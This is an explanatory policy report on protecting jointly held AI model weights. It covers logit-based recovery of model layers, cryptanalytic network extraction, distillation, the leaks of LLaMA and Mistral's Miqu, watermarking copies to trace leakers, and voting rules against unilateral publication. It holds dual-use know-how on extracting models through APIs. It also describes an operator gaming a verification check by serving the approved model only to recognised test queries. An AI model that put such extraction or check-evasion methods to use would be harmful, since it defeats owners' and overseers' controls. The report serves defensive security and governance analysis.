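| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 | −5 |

A customer who sees only the logits can notice that, in every row, column C is twice column A minus column B. The logits for any further prompt would also be a mixture of A and B. The number of independent columns, or rank, is 2, which is the hidden size. In a real model, rounding makes the relation slightly inexact, but the rank is still easy to see.

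Columns A and B also nearly reveal W. Together they equal W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix G, whose columns are the hidden vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2), but the customer doesn't know G. A different model with columns A and B as its last layer would give exactly the same logits if its hidden vectors for the three prompts were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). Carlini and colleagues prove that an outsider can recover W from the logits of a transformer, the standard design for language models, only up to an invertible transformation, because the earlier layers can always compensate for such a change.

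Owners often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, which might remove this ambiguity, because few transformations would turn one set of permitted values into another. Finding the right transformation is very hard in general, though Carlini and colleagues caution that particular cases may be easier.

With OpenAI's permission, they tested five models that it was offering in January 2024:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
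|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper's headline cost of under $20 is for ada and babbage together, and its $2,000 estimate is only for the cheaper of the two GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI confirmed all five sizes. After accounting for the unknown transformation, the researchers found that the recovered layers of ada and babbage were nearly identical to the real ones. They then deleted the data.

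The last layer is a small part of a model. In the LLaMA example it has 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below it, because those layers are not linear.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected almost 6,000 complete sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. From these they estimated a hidden size between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. The guess is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the number. A hidden size of 4,096 would suggest about 7 billion active parameters, though the total could be much larger if the model used only some of its parameters for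 each token.

### How providers changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues knew of no provider that returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a word out of the answers, through a setting called logit bias. An attacker could combine the two features to recover the full list a few tokens at a time. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

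If an API hides the probabilities but still allows logit bias, a customer can infer the logits from which token the model outputs, at roughly ten times the cost. Removing logit bias works better, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues were less confident, because other settings that affect how the model picks tokens might also leak the logits. They suggested other defences, such as adding noise to the logits or disguising the hidden size. In one test they made a version of GPT-2 with a hidden size of 768 look as if it had 1,024.

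Commercial APIs now differ widely in how many probabilities they return. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude return none, Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models returns the top 5, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini return the top 20.

Finlayson and colleagues would rather providers kept these features, because customers can use them to check which model they are getting. The logit lists a model can produce, such as the mixtures of A and B in the toy example, form its signature. In the researchers' test, one full output from a small open model fitted the signature of the training stage that produced it, but not those of the stages just before and after. If the logits for a prompt change but the signature stays the same, the owner has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model.

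Keyholders would have a strong interest in such a check. They could record the signature and the logits for some fixed prompts when they approve a model, then test later whether the operator is still running it. An operator could cheat by using the approved model only for queries it recognises as tests, so the check would also need to cover outputs from ordinary use.

### Exact recovery of deeper networks

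Cryptographers have made the most progress on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input changes, the network's output follows a straight line that bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − 6 and the next layer multiplies the result by 5. The neuron contributes nothing until x reaches 3, after which its contribution rises by 10 for every unit of x. The position of the bend gives the ratio of 6 to 2, and the change in slope gives the product of 2 and 5. Together, these two values determine the neuron's parameters up to a rescaling that no query can detect.

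Researchers recover the first layer from such bends, account for its effect, and then recover the second layer the same way. Small errors in one layer spoil the recovery of the next, and it is often hard to tell which side of a bend a neuron is active on.

A method from 2020 worked in principle for any depth, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed the exponential growth and applied its techniques to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. This was probably not a full recovery from start to finish, since Ito, Miura and Todo date the first such demonstration on trained networks to 2026 in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Until 2026, practical demonstrations also assumed that the attacker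 knew the number and size of the layers. Shen and colleagues recovered both the architecture and the parameters of several ReLU networks, so keeping the architecture secret offers less protection than it once seemed. The keyholders in a joint project would know the architecture anyway.

All these methods need precise numerical outputs. An API that returns only text is closer to the hard-label setting, in which the querier sees only the predicted category. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first method for this setting and reported results for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) describes the same experiments as tiny, with at most four neurons. These descriptions can both be right, because four neurons with 25,000 inputs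 each have 100,000 weights in total.

The later paper offered a method whose running time grows much more slowly, but its tests on trained networks relied partly on reading the network's internal values. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) then showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can halt the attack. Waiting for such a neuron to switch off becomes exponentially harder with depth, so the paper instead proposes recovering the neuron's weights from their effect on deeper layers.

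Ito and colleagues combined this idea with a better way of finding the active side of each bend. In September 2026 they published the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. With the usual input of 784 pixels, each would have about 14,000 parameters. The copies chose the same label as the originals on more than 98% of test inputs, which were random noise rather than real images.

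Most of the conditions that Ito and colleagues assume don't hold for a chatbot. They can submit any numbers as input, including two inputs that differ by a tiny amount, but a chatbot accepts only whole tokens. Their networks also run at high precision and have only simple, fully connected layers.

Several papers from 2026 address the more complicated parts of a transformer, mostly one at a time. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) covers attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate tokens to each other. It describes its setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. Recovering one attention unit takes a number of queries proportional to the square of the input size, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends the result to several units side by side. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks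 by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers the other main component, the feed-forward block, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) covers both components together.

The last of these papers assumes that the querier can feed any vectors into a single block and see the vector that comes out. No text API allows this, but a joint project might if each party holds a slice of the model, because neighbouring parties then exchange such vectors. A slice with only one block would be the most exposed. The changing random matrices that Long and colleagues propose might hinder this attack, though they did not design them for it.

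### Counting the bits

Recovering a trillion-parameter model exactly from text would take at least about 10¹² tokens. At 16 bits each, the parameters contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits.

| Bits per parameter | Bits in a trillion parameters | Minimum number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 960 billion |
| 8 | 8 × 10¹² | 480 billion |
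| 4 | 4 × 10¹² | 240 billion |

Distillation campaigns have reached this scale. The minimum for 4-bit weights falls within Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the campaigns reported in February 2026. If the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba were as long on average as those in the earlier campaigns, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, more than the minimum for 16-bit weights.

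This does not mean that Alibaba could work out Claude's weights. A token carries 16.6 bits only if the querier considers all 100,000 possibilities equally likely, and most text is far more predictable. If the querier can usually narrow the next token down to two equally likely candidates, each token carries one bit, and recovering 16-bit weights takes at least 16 trillion tokens.

However, the minimum offers little reassurance, even to an owner whose model has produced much less text than that. It applies only to exact recovery, and distillation needs far less text, as it did for the student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It also assumes that the querier starts with no knowledge of the weights. A keyholder with an earlier version of the joint model needs to recover only the changes. If these take up a hundredth as many bits as the whole model, the minimum for 16-bit weights falls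 to about 10 billion tokens, which the country in the previous section's example would reach in ten days at a billion tokens a day.

Access to logits lowers the minimum much further. With a hidden size of 8,192, the logits at each position in a text depend on 8,192 numbers, which hold about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. Dividing 1.6 × 10¹³ bits by 131,000 gives 122 million positions, or about three hours of the same country's use.

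Large models remain protected at such volumes because there is no workable method for computing their weights from their answers. Encryption relies on the same kind of protection. A short message and its encrypted form usually contain enough information to determine a 128-bit key, but nobody knows a practical way to compute it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because cryptographers design ciphers to resist this calculation and have spent decades trying to break them. Language models were not designed to resist weight recovery and have received much less scrutiny.

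A trillion-parameter model has about 70 million times as many parameters as Ito and colleagues recovered, and a language model's structure makes recovery much harder. However, complete recovery from labels went from at most four neurons to 96 in two years. A method for large transformers seems unlikely to appear soon, but a joint arrangement may have to last for decades, and anyone who stores a model's answers today would still have them if a better method arrived.

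### What logits add for a keyholder

With present methods, a keyholder who sees full logits can recover the model's hidden size and its last layer up to an unknown transformation, but little else. A project member would already know the hidden size, and the last layer is useless by itself. Carlini and colleagues left open whether such attacks threaten owners more than distillation does. For now, distillation is clearly the greater danger, because the same logits are also an excellent training signal.

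Knowing the last layer can reduce the number of API calls needed for distillation when a keyholder gets only the top few probabilities and can use logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that getting a full list of probabilities from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo takes about 20,000 calls without the last layer's signature and 800 with it. The parties can prevent this by leaving logit bias out of the joint service.

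Internal activations reveal far more about the weights than logits do. In the toy example, a keyholder who also saw the hidden vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2) would know G and could calculate W exactly. The same algebra works for any matrix in the model if the record includes both its inputs and its outputs. A matrix with 8,192 inputs requires about 8,192 independent examples, and every token of ordinary text can supply one, although rounding errors and rarely used parts of the model would raise the number needed. The parties should therefore treat a complete record of activations almost like the weights, and release it only with the consent required to release the weights.

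The parties can limit the release of logits to an amount that allows verification but rules out exact recovery of the model. To find a model's signature, Finlayson and colleagues suggest collecting about 1,000 more outputs than the hidden size, or about 9,200 for a hidden size of 8,192. Later checks need only a few more. If the parties released logits for 100,000 positions in total, these would contain less than a thousandth of the information in a trillion 16-bit weights, so no future method could reconstruct the whole model from them alone. The limit has to cover all members together, because they could pool what they receive, and it would have to be lower for anyone who already holds an earlier version.

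## Authorized copies kept for research and testing

A jointly held model can also escape if someone leaks or keeps a copy that the parties agreed to make. Whoever receives a usable copy has all the weights at once and doesn't need to distil the model or calculate its weights.

### Why the parties would approve copies

Several kinds of work call for a copy, although some of them can do with an encrypted copy or with access to the original:

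| Purpose | What the recipient does | Do plaintext weights have to leave the vault? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | Looks for dangerous abilities, hidden goals and weak safeguards | Rarely, if the evaluator has a good interface |
| Interpretability research | Studies and alters the model's internal computations | Sometimes, because new methods need new kinds of access |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, for a special use or to see what it could learn | No, if the custodian runs the training |
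| Deployment at several sites | Runs the model in more than one data centre | Yes, unless every site has secure hardware |
| Backup | Restores the model after a fire or an attack | No, an encrypted copy is enough |
| Escrow | Holds a copy as a neutral agent and releases it if an agreed event occurs | Not before the event |

A request to evaluate the model is probably the hardest to refuse, because the parties need evaluations to learn what their model can do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how outside evaluators test whether a model could help someone build weapons or automate cyberattacks, whether it covertly pursues goals of its own, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. RUSI, a British defence think tank, produced the study with Google's support and consulted evaluators, AI companies and security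 specialists. Tests before release typically use development checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved during training, and some tests need a version without safeguards. An evaluator's copy can therefore be more dangerous than the model the parties later deploy.

The parties can store encrypted backups in a dozen places at little risk as long as the key stays split. A spare key is more dangerous. Some of the 32 experts that RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) warned that even systems with many layers of protection may give a few people, for example in a legal department, emergency access to all the encryption keys. An escrow agent with a complete spare key could decrypt the model without asking any keyholder, so the parties would do better to give the agent a single share.

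### Why the threshold scheme stops governing a decrypted copy

A threshold scheme controls the key that decrypts the weights, so it can't control a copy that has already been decrypted. Suppose six of nine keyholders approve a one-month test at an outside laboratory, whose machines decrypt the file and store the plaintext weights. The laboratory can then run, copy or retrain the model without any key, even after the month ends. Its copy will still work if the keyholders replace the key, raise the threshold to nine or destroy all their shares.

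According to RAND, someone who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. A testing laboratory would normally have both.

Secure hardware at the laboratory can preserve the keyholders' control, because they can refuse to release the key the next time the software starts.

### Copies that an agreement may forget

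Training and maintenance produce many files that people may not think of as copies of the model. A training run saves checkpoints at intervals so it can restart after a failure, and a late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. Engineers also make compressed copies by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits each, the 397 billion weights of Qwen3.5 shrink from about 400 gigabytes to 200.

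Fine-tuned variants keep most of the original's abilities and add new ones. A variant made with LoRA can be a small separate file, which is useless on its own but works with any copy of the base weights, including a leaked one. The project's own staff will probably also distil small models for everyday use, since they cost less to run. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and can run on a laptop.

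An agreement that protects only "the weights" might cover none of these files. A register of copies would also miss them if it identified each file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, because changing a single weight changes the hash. The agreement could instead cover every file computed from the weights and every model trained on the joint model's outputs. That wording would include even a spam filter trained on a few hundred answers, so the parties would also need a quick way to exempt harmless models.

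### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for non-commercial research to applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories, and approved them case by case. On 3 March, a week after Meta began receiving requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another instead of from a central server. CyberScoop found several torrents within days.

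In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company did not deny the leak or identify the leaker.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta on 6 June that it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure, a category without an adversary, which may describe Meta's part in it even though somebody chose to upload the file.

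The French developer Mistral had shared its model with far fewer recipients. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and, according to VentureBeat, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The employee had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so that a few selected customers could start work quickly.

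People drafting an agreement might overlook a copy like this one because it was old, compressed and derived from another model. Yet The Decoder reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. Users soon converted it to an unquantised format, which made it easier to train further but could not restore the precision lost to rounding.

RAND counts at least one of the two leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time. Neither company described a break-in.

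### Cases from 2025 and 2026

No leak of weights from an authorized copy appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The closest case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it to about 40 companies to help them improve their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), summarising Bloomberg's account in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model the day Anthropic announced this offer, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

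The group used a hosted model, and nobody has reported that it obtained the weights, although the headline used the word "leaked". Anthropic could therefore still shut the group out, an option that Meta and Mistral did not have. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen".

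The lack of newer weight leaks on record is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the owner of a leaked copy may keep quiet. Hurel and colleagues point out that no comprehensive framework exists for publicly reporting misuse of AI models. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI, a legal research organisation, finds it far from clear that these laws covered even the 2026 breach of Hugging Face. A secretly kept copy would be even harder to count.

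### How the risk grows with the number of copies

Let p be the chance that one copy leaks within a year, and n the number of copies. Each copy stays safe with probability 1 − p. If the copies leak independently of one another, all of them stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For twelve copies and a p of 2%, 0.98¹² is 0.785, and the chance of a leak is about 22%. Over several years, the exponent becomes the number of copies times the number of years. The values of p in the table are invented for illustration:

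| Copies | Risk per copy per year | Chance of a leak in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| 12 | 2% | 22% | 70% | 91% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 6% | 26% | 45% |

Cutting the number of copies to a quarter reduces the risk about as much as making each copy four times safer. The reduction is also easier to verify, because the parties can count the copies they approve but can only estimate how safe each one is.

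Independence is a strong assumption, because laboratories may use the same software, hire the same contractors or face the same attacker. If each of the twelve copies has a 2% risk of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak is between 2%, if they all leak together or not at all, and 24%, if no two ever leak in the same year. The formula's 22% is therefore near the top of the range. But a shared weakness usually also adds to each copy's risk. If, on top of the independent 2%, there were a 3% chance each year that an attacker finds a flaw that gives access to all twelve laboratories, the chance of a leak would rise to 24%, and one attacker might take every copy.

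Copies also differ in how well their holders protect them. If eleven laboratories each have a risk of 1% and one has a risk of 10%, the combined risk is 19%, and withdrawing only the riskiest copy reduces it to 10%. RAND likewise says that comprehensive security in one place does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

Nobody has good data on p, the chance that any one copy leaks. Even for the LLaMA leak, calculating a rate per copy would require the number of approved researchers, which the senators asked for. If there had been 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand risk for each would have made at least one leak 63% likely.

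The same reasoning applies to the number of people who can access a single copy. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thinks that interfaces that let people use the weights without copying them would ease much of this conflict.

### What researchers gain from holding the weights

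Researchers have good reasons to want the complete weights. An evaluator who can only ask a model questions can try a limited number of them, and may miss the one that triggers a dangerous behaviour. Stephen Casper and others, as summarised by Hurel and colleagues, argue that such tests can also mislead evaluators about what causes a model's behaviour. With the weights and activations, a researcher can look for the cause directly, for example by switching off part of the model and observing what changes.

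Researchers who hold a copy can also try a new method immediately, without asking the model's owner to add a function to an interface or telling the owner what they are looking for. Even the senators who criticised Meta granted that full access allows research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit.

An evaluator's independence matters more under joint custody than with a single owner, because one reason for an outside evaluation would be to check whether a party has secretly trained the model to favour its own interests. If that party also operates the interface, it could show the evaluator a version without that training. An evaluator with a copy can study the same file repeatedly and compare its hash with the hash the parties approved.

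These arguments are strongest for interpretability research and for investigating suspected tampering. They are weaker for routine tests of dangerous abilities, which mostly require a version without safeguards and a high query limit. Giving every evaluator a full copy would therefore add a lot of risk for little extra knowledge.

### How outside evaluators get access now

Hurel and colleagues use levels of access proposed by other researchers. Black-box access lets a user ask the model questions and receive answers. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's workings, such as token probabilities, and may allow fine-tuning. White-box access includes the weights, activations and training data. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium for questions and answers and high for reading the model's internals. They base these ratings on expert judgement and published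 incidents, and call them indicative.

In May 2026 no international standard set out who should get which level of access. Developers and evaluators agreed on access case by case, and some companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components where appropriate, but it does not define "sufficient".

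Government bodies also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Hurel and colleagues do not describe what technical access either body had. Their framework leaves out government evaluators, so it gives a coalition of governments no template for the case that concerns them most, in which an evaluator works for one of the parties.

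### Research without handing over the file

The least disruptive alternative is an interface that gives approved researchers deeper access to the model. They could read activations, alter them, or fine-tune a temporary version of the model while the weights stay in the vault. The parties would have to decide in advance which operations to offer, and Hurel and colleagues quote earlier research that found "little clarity" about which ones researchers need most. The interface also has to limit what researchers can export, because a complete record of activations can reveal the weights.

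A secure room gives researchers more freedom. They work on the custodian's premises, on machines without an outside connection, and may run any program they like. For its highest security level, RAND recommends rules on data transfer that stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about whether limits on a system's output work at all. Much depends on which file the parties want to keep in. If 100 megabytes may leave the room each day, getting these files out would take:

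| File | Size | Time to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 at 8 bits per weight | 400 GB | 11 years |
| Qwen3.5 at 4 bits per weight | 200 GB | 5.5 years |
| A distilled model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 35 days |

A daily limit thus protects the large model well but a small derived model poorly. It also restricts honest researchers. At one layer of a model with a hidden size of 8,192, the activations for a single token take up about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so a researcher could take home activations for only about 6,100 tokens a day. Researchers would also have to travel, work without their own computers and accept that the host can watch them.

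With secure hardware, researchers don't have to travel, because their laboratory can run the protected model on its own premises. But the parties must approve every program, which hinders research because researchers may rewrite their programs several times a day. The parties could instead approve a general environment that lets researchers run any code but restricts what comes out, as a secure room does.

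When the parties hand out copies, a register can record who holds each one, which version it is, what it is for and when the permission ends. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, outline a possible American regime in which developers of high-risk models would register them and undergo audits and in-person inspections. A register of copies with similar inspections would help the parties notice forgotten checkpoints and expired permissions, but it would be of little use against a holder who made an undeclared copy.

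### Marked copies that identify a leaker

The parties can give each recipient a slightly different file so that they can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. For example, they could secretly choose 10,000 weights and shift each one slightly up or down, in a different random pattern for each recipient. The changes are too small to affect the model's answers noticeably. If a copy appears online, the parties compare those weights with the originals and count how many of the shifts match each recipient's pattern.

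An innocent recipient's pattern should match about 5,000 of the 10,000 nudges by chance, with a standard deviation of 50, while the leaker's pattern matches all of them. If the leaker first compresses the file, and the rounding replaces 90% of the nudges with random differences, the leaker's pattern still matches the 1,000 surviving nudges and about half of the other 9,000. The total of about 5,500 matches is ten standard deviations above what chance would produce.

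Two recipients could compare their files and find the roughly 5,000 chosen weights on which they differ. If they reset these at random, each recipient's pattern would still match the altered copy at about 7,500 of the chosen weights, and the parties would identify both recipients. A larger group could hide its traces better. The parties would also have to undo any reordering of the neurons before counting matches. A new model distilled from the copy would not carry the nudges.

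Marks deter leaks but do not prevent them. The employee leaked Mistral's copy even though it carried a watermark, and Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the customer. A mark also identifies the leaked copy, not the person who leaked it, so the laboratory that received the copy might be the victim of a theft. As with watermarked answers, whoever prepares the marked copies could leak one to frame its recipient. The parties could reduce this risk by generating the marks inside secure hardware and encrypting the list of patterns under the threshold scheme, so that nobody could read it without enough keyholders.

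### Why a holder cannot prove that every copy is gone

When a test ends, the parties will want the laboratory to delete its copy. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require data to be destroyed, and credentials that expire automatically. Expiring credentials work when the laboratory uses the model through an interface, because the custodian can stop answering its requests. If the laboratory has the file on machines the custodian doesn't control, a contract gives the parties grounds for a penalty if they discover a breach, but it does not help them detect it.

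It is difficult for a laboratory to prove that it has deleted every copy of the weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The laboratory can wipe a drive in front of inspectors, but it might have copied the drive the day before. Even an honest laboratory may not know of every copy, since automatic backups and researchers' own machines can contain some.

Inspectors can check that a drive they know about no longer holds the model. They could send 400 gigabytes of random data to a 400-gigabyte drive and ask for all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so if the drive returns everything correctly and has no hidden capacity, it has no room left for the model. This test cannot rule out a copy on another drive. To do that, inspectors would need to have watched the file from the moment it was decrypted, which a secure room or secure hardware makes possible.

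Deletion is much easier if the copy has never existed in plaintext outside secure hardware, because the parties can leave the encrypted files where they are and destroy the key. Under a 6-of-9 scheme, restoring the key takes six shares, so any four keyholders can prevent it by destroying theirs, even if the other five secretly keep theirs, provided that no complete key survives in the hardware or the key service. The parties should therefore encrypt each research copy under its own key, which they can destroy after a test without losing the original model.

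## One party publishing the weights

A keyholder with a usable copy of the joint model could publish it, for instance by uploading the file to a public website, and might do so openly as a matter of policy.

### Who would be able to publish

A party needs plaintext weights to publish the original model. If every party holds a full copy, any of them can publish it. If the parties split the key, only the operator can. Under protected computation, no party can unless the others have approved an export. If a party already has plaintext weights, Forethought's two-thirds rule for releases is only a promise that the party could break.

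Protection has to start before the model is finished, because a member that trained it on its own ordinary machines and encrypted it afterwards could have kept an unencrypted copy, and the others could not check. Training inside secure hardware avoids this.

No custody design prevents a party from distilling the joint model and publishing the resulting student model, which could give everyone access to a narrow, dangerous skill.

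People who download a published model still need machines to run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Just loading it takes a whole server of NVIDIA's B300 chips, according to *Open models recap*, a discussion between Lambert and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect. Lambert thought outsiders might need an extra month to retrain the model and use it at scale. Publication would therefore help well-equipped governments and companies first.

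### Why a party might want to

A party may publish the weights because it believes that open models are safer, or that a few governments have no right to keep such a model to themselves. It may also expect to make money. When Moonshot announced K3, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and within three days the company stopped accepting new subscribers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own machines, because other companies would run it on theirs. A coalition member that sells chips or data-centre services could similarly profit from publication.

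A change of government or management can reverse a party's position. Brand says the Chinese company Tencent used to bar users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea from its models, then adopted a permissive licence under new leadership. An incoming government would inherit a copy of the joint model but might not feel bound by its predecessor's promise.

Disputes between members could also give one of them a motive to publish the weights. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the US government pulled one of Anthropic's leading models in June 2026. A coalition member that depended on another country's data centres might fear the same treatment and publish its copy in retaliation, or to stop the others from keeping the model for themselves.

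Publishing the weights ends everyone's exclusive access, including the publisher's. Secret distillation gives one party a private model and keeps the coalition's lead over outsiders intact, so a party that wants an advantage for itself would normally prefer to distil. Publishing makes more sense for a party that expects to lose its share of the advantage anyway, perhaps because the others are about to expel it or because a partner can run many more copies of the model. Such a party could also use the threat of publishing to win concessions.

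### The unilateralist's curse

If any one of several parties can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them in effect decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the resulting bias towards action the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even if every party wants only the common good and is as likely to underestimate the value of the step as to overestimate it.

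In their model, the step has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each party estimates it as V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, a party takes a harmful step with probability p = 1 − F(−V). With n parties and independent errors, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for leaks from n copies.

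Suppose that publishing the joint model has a value of −1 and that any of five parties could publish it. Each party estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. A party wrongly judges publication to be beneficial if its error is above +1, which has a probability of 16%. All five hold back with probability 0.841⁵ = 0.42, so the chance that at least one publishes is 58%. With nine parties, it is 79%.

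For a clearly worse step, with a value of −2, the risk with nine parties falls to 19%. The curse is therefore most dangerous when the harm is small compared with the parties' uncertainty about it. With a new technology, that uncertainty may be very large, and doubling the standard deviation to 2 would bring the risk back to 79%.

One of the historical examples Bostrom and colleagues give resembles the publication of a distilled student. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

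### Ways to lift the curse

One remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If the five parties pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of publishing when its value is −1 would fall from 58% to 1.3%. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share. For example, a party that explained exactly how the joint model could help someone make a weapon would reveal some of the information it wanted to contain.

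Another remedy requires no communication. Each party considers what it could infer if its own decision determined whether the weights were published. This can happen only if every other party has decided against publishing, which is a sign that its own estimate is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before a party acts on it, assuming that the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each party should act only on estimates above 0.54 if there are two parties, and above 1 if there are four. With four parties and a true value of −1, raising the threshold to 1 reduces the chance of publication from 50% to 9%. If the true value were +1, at least one party would still publish 94% of the time.

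The third remedy is to accept a group decision even when one disagrees with it: in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought." American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the next year. Parties who cannot hold a vote can imagine one and act only if they think a majority would approve.

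A threshold scheme can enforce a vote, provided that nobody holds plaintext weights. The table applies the same model to nine founders under different rules:

| Founders needed to publish | Chance of publishing when the value is −1 | Chance of not publishing when the value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 79% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 (majority) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 6 (Forethought's two-thirds) | 0.09% | 4% |
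| All 9 | Under 0.01% | 79% |

If publication requires unanimity, a single pessimist can block a release that would do good. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A veto rule therefore leads to too few releases, which is as bad as the excess of releases under unilateral publication. Forethought's rule avoids both extremes but leans towards secrecy, which is reasonable if a wrong release is harder to correct than a wrong refusal.

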